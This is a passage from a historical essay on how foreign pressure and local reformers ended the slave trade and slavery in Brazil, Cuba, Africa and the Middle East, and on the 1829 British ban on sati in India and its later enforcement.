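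The British navy still had a treaty right to search Brazilian ships. According to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The gradual suppression of the slave trade in the 19th century*, British officials kept trying to widen the grounds for capture and Brazilian diplomats kept objecting, and these disputes at first slowed abolition. In March 1845 Brazil announced that the right of search had expired.

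Parliament answered that August with the Aberdeen Act. The act relied on the piracy article in the treaty of 1826, which had not expired, to let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and British courts try them without a Brazilian judge. Brazilians saw this as an attack on their independence. The act did not stop the trade. By British Foreign Office estimates, traders landed more than 50,000 slaves in Brazil each year from 1846 to 1849, well above the number for 1845.

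Parliament had made matters worse in 1846 by lowering the duty on foreign sugar. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* describes this as opening the British market, then the center of the world's sugar trade, to producers outside the British colonies. Protecting colonial sugar had been costing British consumers more than £5 million a year. With less protection, they could buy more slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba, which made slaves more profitable to own there even as the navy made them riskier to deliver.

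In 1850 Palmerston extended the campaign into Brazilian waters. In late June the steamship *Cormorant* entered the southern port of Paranaguá, seized ships suspected of slaving and exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort on its way out. Other British warships searched along the coast. Brazil's navy could not keep them out, and its government faced a possible blockade. In September its parliament passed Law 581, which banned the trade again.

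This time officials enforced the ban. Law 581 gave a court in Rio de Janeiro, the Auditoria Geral da Marinha, jurisdiction over slave-trading cases. Richards (2023) argues in *Anti-Slave-Trade Sovereignty* that the court made the threat of punishment credible and helped end the trade by 1856. Most of the decline had come by 1851, when the Foreign Office counted only about 3,000 slaves landed. Landowners who had bought smuggled slaves still went before the ordinary courts, where they had less to fear, and this must have made the law easier for them to accept.

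### Why the law of 1850 worked

According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, Brazil's ban on the slave trade worked in the 1850s, after failing in the 1830s, because the Brazilian state had become more capable and its leaders had changed their calculations. The article quotes and criticizes a book on the British Empire by the historian Niall Ferguson, who gives the simplest explanation, that Britain sent warships and Brazil gave in. It objects that this account leaves out Brazil's own part in ending the trade.

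The objection is fair, but comparing 1831 with 1850 does not show that state capacity mattered more than force, because both had changed. In 1831 Brazil had a weak government, and no British warships were firing on its ports. The late 1840s are a more useful comparison. The government was already much stronger by then and the Royal Navy was seizing Brazilian ships at sea, yet imports of enslaved people were very high. The change in the summer of 1850 was that British warships entered Brazil's harbors.

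Leslie Bethell, who made the classic case for British pressure in 1970, and Needell both treat that pressure as central. They disagree more about emphasis than about what happened. Richards found that abolition strengthened Brazilian sovereignty, which supports Needell's emphasis on Brazil's leaders because it suggests what they gained. Britain had less excuse to police Brazil's coast if Brazil did so itself.

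Dale Graden gives more of the credit to enslaved people, arguing that their resistance in Brazil, together with Palmerston's pressure, persuaded the Brazilian government to act. British abolitionists noticed the connection at the time. The Scottish diplomat David Turnbull, who organized petitions in Jamaica in the late 1840s for stronger action against the trade, had told the Foreign Office that resistance by slaves and free black people could help to end it. Brazilian politicians had reason to worry that each new shipload of Africans made a revolt more likely.

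Fear of revolt explains the timing of Brazil's September 1850 law less well than British force does. Muslim slaves and freedmen led a major uprising in Bahia in 1835, yet the trade grew over the following years, which suggests that fear alone could not close it. Fear may still have contributed to the lack of opposition to the law by making some slaveholders less willing to defend the trade once the British were in the harbors.

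The evidence favors Bethell and Needell on the main point. Brazilian planters were buying slaves in very large numbers until the year the trade closed, so the trade was not dying out on its own. Nobody can say how long it would have lasted without the warships, but at the rate of the late 1840s, each additional year would have brought at least 50,000 more people to Brazil. If the Brazilian government had been unable to enforce the law itself, the navy would probably have had to stay in the harbors for years.

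### Cuba and the American flag

Cuba was a Spanish colony, and Spain had signed a treaty in 1817 that let British warships search Spanish ships for slaves. But fifty years of British patrols and diplomacy did not close the Cuban market to slave traders. Many of the later slave ships sailed under the American flag, and British officers could not search them without risking a conflict with the United States.

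The American Civil War removed that protection. Abraham Lincoln's government accepted a mutual right of search in 1862, which let Britain search the ships it had been chasing, and Cuba ended its part in the trade in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to British coercion, but Marques (2013), in *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, gives the war a central role. *Envoys of Abolition* (2019) calls Lincoln's coming to power highly influential. The pressure on Cuba was external in either case, since neither Britain nor the United States governed the island.

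Kaufmann and Pape's 80 percent is therefore better understood as the share of the trade that British pressure helped to end. Brazilian officials deserve part of the credit for ending the trade to Brazil, and Lincoln's government deserves much of the credit for ending the trade to Cuba.

### Violence within Africa

The ban of 1807 had effects in Africa that its supporters did not intend. Fenske and Kala (2017), in *1807*, studied whether it led to more wars between Africans. They used a historical list of conflicts that each killed at least 32 people in battle. They compared areas within 1,000 kilometers of a slave-trading port with areas between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometers away, before and after 1807. In its simplest form, the estimate is

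(conflicts near ports after 1807 − conflicts near ports before) − (conflicts farther away after 1807 − conflicts farther away before).

The second bracket removes changes that affected both areas. Fenske and Kala also allowed for existing trends and found that the areas near ports had 1.5 to 2 more conflicts a year after 1807, compared with about one a year before. When they repeated the test with other years as the dividing line, they found a statistically significant jump only around 1807.

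Violence rose both in West Africa and south of the equator, but for different reasons. In West Africa, slave exports and prices fell, and rulers who had depended on the trade for revenue, guns and horses tried to hold on to power by force. The kingdom of Asante, in what is now Ghana, lost £200,000 to £400,000 worth of imports a year. South of the equator, where violence rose more, demand grew as the trade moved there, and African suppliers met it by capturing more people in war. The increase in violence was smaller in areas suited to palm oil and similar crops, probably because people there had something else to sell.

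The increase in African wars after 1807 could simply reflect Europeans recording more of them. Fenske and Kala checked this by leaving out areas near explorers' routes, and the increase remained. They also excluded the regions of the West African jihads and, separately, South Africa, with similar results. The comparison still rests on only two large areas, and its list has only 677 African conflicts over five centuries, so many small wars must be missing.

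The navy's role in causing the violence is less clear. The squadron that went to West Africa in 1808 had two ships, too few to disrupt a whole coast at once. Britain's withdrawal from the trade was a much larger shock, because its ships had been carrying about half of all the slaves, and the United States banned imports at almost the same time. The early increase in conflict was therefore mostly a side effect of internal reform in these two countries. The patrols and search treaties probably added to the conflict later by pushing the trade south of the equator.

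### What happened to the people freed

People rescued by the navy rarely went home. The voyage to a court could take months, and captives died during it at rates close to those of the Atlantic crossing. The act of 1807 made the captives the property of the Crown and required officials to enlist them or bind them as apprentices for up to 14 years. Lester reports that the British forced at least 8,000 men into the army and navy. In Sierra Leone, colonists at first bought freed Africans out of a cattle pen, and officials eventually assigned at least 75,000 people to masters as laborers and servants.

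Many of the Africans the navy freed had to move again. After Britain ended slavery in its colonies, officials shipped about 15,000 people from Sierra Leone to the West Indies, where planters were short of workers. The navy landed 24,000 people on the Atlantic island of St Helena, and 18,000 survived. Officials sent most of the survivors to the Caribbean or the Cape Colony and none back to their homelands. In Brazil and Cuba, buyers traded supposedly free Africans much as they traded slaves, and many apprenticeships lasted years or decades longer than they should have.

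These people were still probably better off, on average, than they would have been as slaves on a Brazilian or Cuban plantation. An apprenticeship was supposed to end, and some freed Africans did well in Sierra Leone, including Samuel Ajayi Crowther, who became the first Anglican bishop of West Africa. But the figure of 150,000 people freed is a misleading measure of what the patrols achieved if it is taken to mean that all of them could then live as they liked, or even that they were safe from the slave trade. Richards recounts in *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange* that three men, Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp, went to a magistrate in Freetown in December 1844. The navy had taken all three off slave ships years before, and they swore that traders had recently captured and sold them again.

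## What did foreign pressure achieve against slavery inside other countries?

The Royal Navy landed tens of thousands of rescued Africans in the colony of Sierra Leone, yet slavery remained legal in the surrounding British protectorate until 1928. In the early 1920s, a British official warned runaways there that they would count as slaves again if they went home without buying their freedom, according to the government paper *Sierra Leone*. Ali (2020) studied the records of more than 1,100 fugitives and concluded that slaves often had to free themselves because colonial governments were unable or unwilling to end slavery.

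### What a navy could reach

In September 1888 a 15-year-old named Khamis dived off a slave ship near Muscat, in Oman, and swam to a British warship. Cheriau, in *The British Navy and the fight against the slave trade*, describes his escape as typical of many. In 1875 the Admiralty had forbidden its sailors to help fugitive slaves, because Britain's allies in the Indian Ocean relied on slaves to produce dates, cloves and pearls. An outcry in Britain soon forced the Admiralty to drop the order.

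The order reflected a legal limit on Britain, whose search treaties did not cover slaveholding on land in an independent state. Even at sea, the navy freed only about 22,000 people in the Indian Ocean between 1807 and 1888. Estimates of the number traded range from 800,000 to more than 2 million, so the navy rescued fewer than 3 in 100. Cheriau cites the historian Matthew Hopper's finding that the trade declined only in the 1920s, when Arabia's date and pearl exports collapsed.

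Britain could do more on land when the slaveholders were its own subjects. In the 1860s it made Indian merchants in Zanzibar, an island sultanate off East Africa, give up their slaves without compensation. Wahab's *Emancipation and Post-emancipation in Zanzibar* counts 9,593 people in the registers of slaves freed there in the 1860s and 1870s. Three-quarters had belonged to Indians, and naval patrols had captured the rest.

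### Freedom for those who asked

Colonial governments had authority over every slaveholder in their territory, but the British usually preferred a cautious measure called abolishing the legal status of slavery, which they had used in India in 1843. Courts stopped recognizing property in people, so a master could no longer sue for a runaway's return and risked prosecution if he used force. Officials did not free slaves themselves. *Sierra Leone* quotes Frederick Lugard, who governed Northern Nigeria from 1900 to 1906, calling the result "permissive freedom". Masters did not have to dismiss their slaves, and the law did not intervene as long as master and slave got along.

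Britain applied the "India model" of abolition to the Gold Coast, now part of Ghana, in 1874, the year it made the territory a colony. Odijie (2024) writes in *Exploring African Abolitionism* that the colonial secretary, Lord Carnarvon, chose this model because it cost less than the alternatives. It offered slaveholders no compensation and freed slaves no land. The governor told the chiefs that he would not break up households by force and that it was up to them to keep their slaves happy enough to stay.

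Many slaves left anyway. In June 1875 three missionaries reported that about 100 had walked out in Kibi, a royal town in the Akim region. According to their letter, *Asante, Mohr and Werner to the Slave Emancipation Commission*, the king tried to bring them back by force but mostly failed because the mission protected them. Many of the royal family's slaves said they would have stayed if the king had announced the law and promised to treat them humanely. In other Akim towns the chiefs did announce it and gave former slaves the rights of citizens. Those people stayed, so a count of departures would leave out what they gained.

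Women used the new courts more consistently than men, according to *'I Am a Slave Not a Wife'* (Brivio 2017). Abinabah Boduah sued her former master for her children and won. A man sued Adjua Dahbah, who was 14, claiming she was his wife. She answered that he had skipped the ceremonies owed to a free bride because she was a slave, and the court let her go where she liked. A woman benefited from proving that she had been a slave, because a wife who left could owe her husband the money he had paid for the marriage.

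Historians disagree about how much the 1874 law disrupted the Gold Coast. Gerald McSheffrey thought it profoundly upset local society, while Raymond Dumett and Marion Johnson thought it changed little because slavery there was mild. The missionaries' letter suggests that its effect varied from town to town. The law did not end the buying of slaves. *Francis Fearon's ideas and hidden network of African antislavery* recounts that in 1890 a British campaigning society put the number of child slaves in the colony and nearby British territory at 5,000 or more.

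Northern Nigeria was a much larger test. Between 1897 and 1903, Britain conquered the Sokoto Caliphate, a Muslim state with at least a million slaves, and presented the conquest as a campaign against slavery. Many slaves believed this and deserted their masters. Lovejoy and Hogendorn, in *Slow Death for Slavery* (1993), think that probably hundreds of thousands had done so by 1906.

Lugard's officials wanted far fewer slaves to leave. They discouraged and even obstructed fugitives, and denied them land in most areas worth farming. Slaves who wanted formal freedom had to buy it, under Islamic rules that the British tried to make binding on masters. They also had to pay colonial taxes, and pay their masters a fee called *murgu* for permission to work elsewhere.

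The land policy mattered because the value of a right to leave depends on how well a person can live after leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slave who ran away and farmed his own plot could keep 100 baskets of grain a year. His master would have to let him keep about as much to stop him from leaving. If officials refused him land and he could earn only 40 baskets' worth as a laborer, the master could take the other 60 and still expect him to stay.

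In Northern Nigeria, children born after March 31, 1901 were free, but Britain did not declare the remaining slaves free until 1936. Meanwhile, officials announced almost every year that slavery was "virtually dead". Women gained the least, and *Concubinage and the Status of Women Slaves in Early Colonial Northern Nigeria* (Lovejoy 1988) found that British rule did not improve the condition of women slaves, particularly concubines. Lugard governed through the caliphate's aristocracy and had to accommodate it.

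### Treaties, threats and long delays

Where a local ruler remained in charge, foreign governments usually began with the trade. Slaveholding often stayed legal for generations afterward.

| Country | Early measure against the trade | Law against slavery itself | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanzibar | 1822 treaty with Britain | 1897 | 75 |
| Ottoman Empire, later Turkey | 1857 ban on the African trade | 1933 | 76 |
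| Ethiopia | 1923 promise to the League of Nations | 1942 | 19 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1927 treaty with Britain | 1962 | 35 |
| Yemen (North) | 1934 treaty with Britain | 1962 | 28 |
| Oman | 1822 treaty with Britain | 1970 | 148 |
| Mauritania | 1905 French colonial decree | 1981 | 76 |

Zanzibar faced the most direct force. In 1873 Britain demanded that Sultan Barghash stop all slave shipments, a year after a cyclone had destroyed most of his planters' clove trees. He complained that he had a spear at each eye and had to choose which would pierce him. He refused until Britain threatened a blockade, then signed the agreement and closed the slave market. Smuggling continued, and planters on the neighboring island of Pemba came to depend on slaves even more. An 1875 list shows 255 landowners there with an average of 54 slaves each.

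*East Africa and the Legal Abolition of Slavery* describes Zanzibar's 1890 decree restricting slavery as essentially a dead letter. In August 1896 British warships shelled the palace to remove a prince who had taken the throne without British approval. The dispute was over the succession, but the sultan whom Britain then installed abolished slavery's legal status the following April.

Under the decree, slaves had to apply to a court for their freedom and show that they had somewhere to live and a way to support themselves. By the end of 1901, 13,264 people had become free, less than a tenth of the 140,000 that newspapers as far away as New Zealand had reported (Otago Witness, *Abolishing Slavery*). Owners had released 28 percent of the 13,264 without claiming compensation. Concubines could leave only if they proved cruelty, until a further decree removed that exception in July 1909 (Hansard).

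Despite the low figure, the other slaves may still have gained something. Wahab reports that conditions on the plantations improved because masters and slaves both knew that freedom was available on request. This claim comes from colonial officials, who had an interest in making it, but a complaint by one of them inadvertently supports it. Basil Cave, the British consul, said that masters no longer dared to discipline the women of their households, because the women would go straight to the courts if treated severely (*Slavery and Morality*, a newspaper report of 1903). Cave's concern was sexual morals, but he was also describing slaves who could now threaten to leave.

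Foreign pressure on the Ottoman Empire was more diplomatic than naval. The empire closed Istanbul's public slave market in 1846 and banned the African slave trade in 1857. According to *Fighting the Minor Evils* (Karamursel, 2025), the ban was a condition of its entry into the Concert of Europe, the great powers' diplomatic group. In an 1880 convention with Britain, printed in The Gazette, the sultan again promised to keep African slaves out and to punish traders.

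None of this made it illegal to own a slave. Traffickers kept bringing hundreds of people into Ottoman Libya, though local officials made it easier for slaves already there to obtain their freedom, according to *How Slaves Claimed Their Manumission in Ottoman Libya After Slave Trade Prohibition*. Fatma Aliye, a leading novelist, was still buying slaves for her Istanbul household in the early twentieth century. By the time the Turkish republic formally abolished slavery in 1933, under a League of Nations convention, it had largely disappeared. Foreign pressure probably contributed to the decline by making new slaves harder to get.

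Ethiopia promised to work toward ending slavery when it joined the League of Nations in 1923. Membership seemed to offer protection against colonial powers that might use slavery as an excuse to invade. The government decreed gradual emancipation in 1924 but had little control over many of the slaveholding provinces. Italy did use slavery as an excuse when it invaded in 1935, and proclaimed abolition as its troops advanced. Emperor Haile Selassie returned with the British army in 1941 and abolished slavery the next year. He had been moving toward abolition for almost two decades, so the war probably sped up the law rather than caused it.

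Saudi Arabia and Yemen both abolished slavery in the fall of 1962. Yemen did so as a new republic, after officers overthrew the imam in September. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Faisal announced abolition in November and offered compensation to owners. President Kennedy had urged him to reform in Washington a month earlier, and Egyptian radio was attacking the Saudi monarchy as backward. The revolution in Yemen probably influenced Faisal at least as much, because he could see that a monarchy that delayed reform might be overthrown.

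In Oman, Britain signed treaties against the slave trade for generations and gave manumission papers to slaves who reached its officials in the Gulf, but it did not make the sultans free their slaves. In 1970 Qaboos bin Said deposed his father with British help and abolished slavery within months. Britain helped him because it wanted a ruler who could win a war against rebels in southern Oman. The case resembles dueling in the American South, where outside force also removed the old order for reasons unrelated to the practice.

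France ruled Mauritania until 1960. Rossi (2017) notes that from 1903 masters in French West Africa could no longer use French courts to recover runaway slaves, and France banned slave trading there in 1905. But French officers in the desert mostly left slaveholders alone, and slavery continued after independence. The 1981 law abolishing slavery owed more to Mauritanians. Descendants of slaves had founded a movement called El Hor in 1978, and the sale of a woman in 1980 set off protests. The military government then passed the law, but it set no penalty for keeping slaves.

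Slaveholding became a crime in Mauritania only in 2007, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and a court first convicted someone under the law in 2011. A 2015 law doubled the maximum sentence. In 2019 the United States withdrew Mauritania's trade preferences because of forced labor. Walk Free's *Global Slavery Index* (2023) estimates that 149,000 Mauritanians, or 32 in every 1,000, were living in modern slavery in 2021, the third-highest rate in the world. The estimate includes forced labor and forced marriage, so the number of people born into slavery must be smaller. Mauritania's governments have generally admitted only to "vestiges" of slavery, which is hard to reconcile with the convictions in their own courts.

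### Brazil in 1888

Brazil freed its last slaves without a foreign threat. It had about 1.5 million slaves in 1872 and roughly 700,000 in 1887. An 1871 law freed the children of slave mothers, though masters could keep them working until they were 21. In the 1880s abolitionists held rallies, bought people's freedom and ran escape networks, and the province of Ceará ended slavery on its own in 1884.

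Slaves in Brazil began leaving the coffee plantations of São Paulo in large groups. In October 1887 army officers asked Princess Isabel, who was ruling as regent, not to make soldiers hunt them. Some planters freed their slaves, hoping they would stay for the harvest. Parliament passed abolition in less than a week in May 1888, with no compensation for owners and nothing for the people it freed.

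Slaves in Northern Nigeria also left in huge numbers, and fifteen years later they were still struggling to get land. The main difference from Brazil was how the authorities responded. Brazilian soldiers did not want to catch runaways, and much of the urban public sided with the runaways. British officials in Nigeria governed through the masters and worried about losing their support.

Foreign coercion still contributed to Brazil's abolition. After British warships helped close the slave trade, planters could not replace the slaves who died or bought their freedom, so each decade there were fewer slaveholders to defend slavery. But the runaways and the abolitionists, not the warships, were the reason slavery ended in 1888 rather than, say, 1910.

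### Forced labor after abolition

Critics of colonial abolition point out that the governments that banned slavery often forced Africans to work for them. The worst case was the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Leopold hosted an international conference against the slave trade in Brussels in 1889–90, and his agents then took hostages to make villagers collect rubber. France used forced labor in West Africa until 1946. On the Gold Coast, Brivio finds that forced labor and the pawning of girls for debt seem to have flourished in the early twentieth century, partly because slavery's decline had left households short of workers.

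Zanzibar's courts replaced some slavery with labor contracts. Under these, a freed slave worked three days a week on a plantation in return for land and could not move without the court's consent. The courts had approved about 5,200 such contracts by 1905. Wahab writes that many thought this arrangement comparable to slavery. Yet the work took three or four hours on each working day, which left freed slaves most of the week to grow their own crops or work for pay elsewhere.

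In Northern Nigeria the British relied more on taxes. A memorandum on taxation, *Northern Nigeria*, describes the need for coin to pay taxes as a powerful stimulant to labor. It also insists that the government paid each worker in person and only rarely took labor in place of taxes. Such a tax pushes people into work they might not choose, but unlike slaves, they have some choice of employer.

Defenders of legal abolition reply that it gave slaves the power to leave, and that this was worth having even under harsh colonial rule. The Gold Coast court records support them. Boduah got her children back from a man who had owned them, and no later labor levy gave him the right to take them again. The argument is much weaker for the Congo, where being able to leave a master did little to help a villager whose wife the rubber agents were holding hostage.

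## How much did local reformers do for bans credited to outside powers?

In 1829 the East India Company, which ruled much of India for Britain, banned sati, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. By then the Bengali scholar Rammohun Roy had been attacking sati in print for more than ten years, although he advised the governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, against a public ban. *Bentinck* (1965) recounts that the writer Edward Thompson still gave Bentinck nearly all the credit.

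### How common sati was

From 1815, officials in the Bengal Presidency, the East India Company's largest territory, reported each sati with the widow's name, age and caste. They counted about 8,100 cases from 1815 to 1828, including 378 in 1815, 839 in 1818 and 463 in 1828. Bengal had more than 90 percent of the cases in the Company's three presidencies.

Even there, sati was rare. Yang (1987), in *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century*, estimates that about 250,000 Hindu women in the presidency lost their husbands in 1824, and that roughly 600 of them, or 0.2 percent, burned themselves. In Hughli, one of the worst districts, the share in 1822 was 0.7 percent. These figures are rough because Yang had to take the age structure for Hughli from much later censuses.

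Almost half of the widows were 50 or older, and many were poor. Of the 79 husbands in Hughli's 1822 report, 41 had died poor. A few women burned themselves long after the funeral, including a 90-year-old named Lugnee whose husband had been dead for 25 years. Yang thinks that for many of the widows sati was a form of ritual suicide, an escape from a miserable widowhood. Some scholars instead blame Bengal's inheritance law, which gave widows a limited right to their husbands' land and so gave relatives a motive to get rid of them. CHNM, a history center at George Mason University, cites Yang's findings as evidence against this theory, because poor widows had little to inherit.

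The counts missed any sati that nobody reported to the police. Lord Hastings, governor-general until 1823, suspected there were very many. The counts also left out the princely states, where Indian rulers governed under British protection.

### Permission under supervision

The East India Company had promised in 1772 not to interfere with Indian religion, and one governor-general would not even let a district official talk a widow out of burning. In 1813, after consulting Hindu legal scholars, the Company compromised by telling the police to allow a sati if the widow consented, and to stop it if somebody had forced or drugged her, or if she was pregnant or under 16.

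Critics said that a policeman standing by the pyre made the burning look official. Bentinck came to agree. In *Rationale for banning Sati 1829*, the minute explaining his decision, he reported a general opinion that the rules had done more harm than good by lending sati "a sort of sanction". Recorded cases more than doubled between 1815 and 1818, but this is weak evidence that the rules encouraged sati, because a cholera epidemic that began in 1817 killed many husbands and officials were probably also getting better at counting.

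The rules also restrained magistrates who wanted to do more. In Jessore district, an acting magistrate named Pigou went beyond his legal powers to prevent satis. The district had 30 in 1824, 16 in 1825, three in 1826 and none in the next two years, and Bentinck knew of no public protest. The 1824 figure was unusually high, since there were only 14 cases in 1823, but chance can hardly explain two years without any. When Pigou tried the same in Cuttack, his superiors stopped him because it was illegal.

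Some Jessore families may have taken their widows to a neighboring district for sati, as seems to have happened elsewhere. No satis took place inside Calcutta, where English law applied, but the suburbs averaged 41 a year between 1815 and 1821. The French prevented sati in their settlement at Chandernagore, and people there held the ceremony on British territory instead.

### Rammohun Roy's campaign

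Rammohun published his first tract against sati in 1818, in Bengali and then in English, as a dialogue between a defender of the practice and an opponent. He argued that the oldest lawgivers, above all Manu, told a widow to live a chaste and simple life. He acknowledged that later texts promised heaven to a widow who burned, but Hindu scripture ranked acts done for a reward below the selfless pursuit of God, so burning was at best the inferior choice. Even those texts, he added, required her to enter the fire freely, whereas relatives in Bengal often tied her to the corpse and held her down with bamboo poles, which was murder by the standards of the scriptures that sati's defenders cited.

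The argument let devout Hindus reject sati without abandoning Hinduism, much as the British army's new Articles of War later let officers apologize without losing their honor. The argument had limited success. Bentinck thought opinion had changed among the upper classes of Calcutta but not at all in the wider population.

Rammohun's advice to Bentinck survives only in Bentinck's own report of their conversation. Rammohun thought the government could suppress sati quietly, by making it more difficult and using the police. He thought a public law would make Hindus suspect that the British had tolerated their religion only while fighting for power, and would now force Christianity on them.

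Bentinck had been governor of Madras in 1806, when Indian soldiers at Vellore mutinied over a supposed attack on their religious customs, and he lost his post as a result. He therefore surveyed 49 army officers on how the troops would react to a ban on sati. Five opposed any interference with the practice, 24 wanted an immediate public ban, and 20 wanted to end it by less direct means, which was close to what Rammohun had suggested.

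Bentinck conceded that quiet suppression would work just as well, but said Parliament had bound him to rule by law. He also saw less need for caution "now that we are supreme". He described the ban as following public opinion, but nearly all the opinions he cited came from British judges, policemen and officers.

### The ban and the appeal

Regulation XVII of 4 December 1829 made sati a crime. Anyone who helped was guilty of culpable homicide even if the widow had asked for help, and the courts could impose a death sentence on people who had forced or drugged her. The 1813 distinction between voluntary and forced sati now affected only the punishment.

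Rammohun probably influenced the wording of the ban more than the decision to impose it. In his minute, Bentinck had agreed with the Sanskrit scholar Horace Wilson that it was a dangerous evasion to deny that sati was an essential part of Hinduism. Yet the regulation's preamble, printed with *Bentinck's Minute on Sati*, follows Rammohun's argument almost point for point. It states that Hinduism nowhere makes sati an imperative duty and that, under Hindu teaching, it is preferable for a widow to live in purity and retirement.

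Orthodox Hindus in Calcutta petitioned against the regulation. According to World History Commons, they argued that custom and scripture supported sati, that widows chose it out of devotion, and that the government should not interfere in religion or family life. When Bentinck turned them down, they appealed to the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from British territories overseas. Rammohun organized an address thanking Bentinck and traveled to England with a petition supporting the ban. The Privy Council rejected the orthodox appeal in 1832.

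Rammohun had advised against the law, so he did more for it after it passed than before. The petitioners wanted to present the ban as a Christian attack on Hinduism, which was harder while Rammohun, a well-known Brahman, was in London defending the ban.

### Lata Mani's criticism

The historian Lata Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the debate over sati was hardly about the women. Officials asked what scripture permitted, missionaries attacked the scriptures, and Rammohun and his opponents both cited them in their arguments. All of them used sati to argue about what Hindu tradition really was, and hardly anyone asked what the widow wanted or what it was like for her. Major (2004), in *Pious Flames*, summarizes Mani as saying that the British were concerned with how far colonial control could reach into religion.

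The records support much of this. Bentinck's government surveyed district officials and army officers, but the University of Nottingham, which holds his papers, notes that women's voices are almost entirely missing from the papers. Officials used the remarks column in the yearly reports mainly to note breaches of the rules.

Mani's criticism applies less to Rammohun than to the officials. Rammohun ended his second tract, in 1820, with a long defense of women, asking when men had ever given them a fair chance to show their abilities. Two years later he wrote in favor of their right to inherit. Major argues that Mani focuses too narrowly on official debate and misses how far British reactions to sati came from arguments in Britain about suicide, religion and women's nature.

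The same dispute continues. The novelist Amish Tripathi argues that the British exaggerated sati to make Indian society look barbaric. Mani, in *Can We Please Center Women When Discussing Sati?*, replies that Tripathi is still using the terms of the colonial debate, in which sati is a rare tradition that strong-willed women choose. Tripathi is right that sati was rare, but its rarity does not show that the women who burned had much choice.

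### After the ban

Officials stopped counting satis systematically once the practice was illegal, so nobody knows exactly how widely people obeyed the ban. Police and crime reports suggest that they mostly did. Yang finds that districts with many satis before 1829 soon had only one or two a year, although the colonial police were weak. He attributes this to the small number of families who practiced sati and the cooperation of Indian reformers.

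Admiration for sati long outlasted the practice. In 1927 about 5,000 people cheered as a Brahman widow burned in Patna district. Saxena (2023) shows in *Policing Sati* that cases continued in Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh after independence in 1947. After a brigadier's widow burned in Jodhpur in 1954, about 80,000 people visited the site within three weeks. In the 1970s and 1980s India had about one publicized case a year.

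On 4 September 1987, 18-year-old Roop Kanwar, who had been married for less than a year, burned on her husband's pyre before a large crowd in the village of Deorala in Rajasthan. Some people said his family had drugged her. Women's groups marched in protest, and defenders of sati held a rally of 70,000 people. Rajasthan quickly passed a measure against sati, and the national parliament followed with its own law. Anyone who abets a sati can face death or life imprisonment under the national law, and publicly praising a sati carries one to seven years in prison. A widow who attempts sati can also be imprisoned.

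The tougher law has been hard to enforce. Saxena argues that it discouraged witnesses, because admitting they had watched could mean admitting to a crime. Nine years after Kanwar's death, a court acquitted all 39 people on trial over it for lack of evidence. Outlook India's *Celebrating A Death* describes the village rejoicing. NDTV reports 25 acquittals in 2004 and eight more in October 2024 in a separate case over glorifying her death. In PUCL's *Joint statement by women's organisations* (2024), campaigners accuse both of the state's main parties of refusing to appeal earlier acquittals for fear of losing the votes of Rajputs, Kanwar's caste.

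Still, the ban has lasted almost eighty years since the British left. Independent India could have repealed it, but instead made it stricter because its own women's movement demanded that.

### Tunisia in 1846

Ahmad Bey, who ruled Tunis under the loose authority of the Ottoman sultan, abolished slavery in January 1846, two years before France did in its colonies. The British consul, Sir Thomas Reade, had brought up the slave trade with him in 1841. That year Ahmad banned the export of slaves and closed the Tunis slave market, and in 1842 he declared that children born to slaves would be free.

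In 1846 he gave his religious scholars reasons for going further. Masters were mistreating their slaves, contrary to Islamic law, and many of the slaves had probably been free Muslims whom nobody could lawfully enslave. Runaways were also seeking protection from foreign consuls, which weakened his authority. The leading scholars of both the country's schools of law approved.

He also had a diplomatic motive. France had invaded Algeria, to his west, in 1830, and the Ottomans had retaken direct control of Tripoli, to his east, in 1835, so British goodwill was very valuable to him. But Britain did not threaten him as it later threatened the sultan of Zanzibar, so this was influence, not coercion. Without Reade, he would probably have acted later or not at all. Reade's request does not explain why he went on to abolish slavery itself after banning the trade, since Britain was content to leave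 slavery alone in other friendly Muslim states.

Enforcement was poor outside the towns. In 1890, under French rule, a new decree added penalties for keeping slaves.

### Francis Fearon in Accra

On the Gold Coast, where Britain had abolished the legal status of slavery in 1874, African reformers wanted a stronger measure than the colonial government did. The newspaper editor James Hutton Brew proposed compensation for owners and land for freed slaves. Others petitioned the queen, but their petitions had to go through the governor, who told London that they came from slave owners.

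From 1890, Francis Fearon, a rum trader in Accra and the son of a freed slave, bypassed the governor by writing secretly about slavery to the Aborigines' Protection Society in London. The society took his evidence to the Colonial Office and *The Times*. *Francis Fearon's ideas and hidden network of African antislavery* describes how a court official let Fearon copy the confidential register of slave-dealing cases. The register listed two cases in 1888 and 36 in the sixteen months after a district commissioner named MacMunn began to prosecute in earnest.

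The register also recorded how the governor, Sir William Griffith, responded. MacMunn had convicted Fanny Hagan of buying a girl called Nyamie Domah for £5, and the court had freed the child. Griffith ordered the court to give her back. He admitted this, explaining that the girl was well treated and a playmate of Hagan's daughter. In another case he stopped the prosecution and had seven girls returned to the people accused of dealing in them. He later dismissed MacMunn.

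Fearon argued that even mild slavery was unacceptable, because it separated families and because buyers in Accra, however kind, gave raiders in the interior a reason to capture more children. He proposed spending the fines from slave dealers on homes and schools for freed children, but Griffith refused. Fearon had more success against a plan to register "alien children", which he thought would let owners register their slaves. The government denied this and then dropped the plan.

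This was the boomerang pattern, in which local activists seek help abroad, except that the government blocking Fearon was the British one that had passed the ban.

### Would the reformers have succeeded anyway?

Lord Amherst, Bentinck's predecessor, expected sati to die out by itself before long as "useful and rational learning" advanced each year, according to The News Minute's *The Fight to burn women alive*. The counts seem to support him if one starts from the peak of 839 in 1818. A straight line from there to 463 in 1828 reaches zero around 1840. If deaths would have followed that line, a fully effective ban prevented about 2,200 of them. If they would have stayed at 463 a year, it prevented more than 5,000 by 1840.

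The higher figure is more believable. The number in 1828 was still above its 1815 level, and part of the decline just before then came from magistrates like Pigou, not from changing opinion. The crowds of 1927 and 1987 also count against Amherst's view, since education had spread a great deal in India by then. Rammohun's side might have won eventually, but probably not for several decades.

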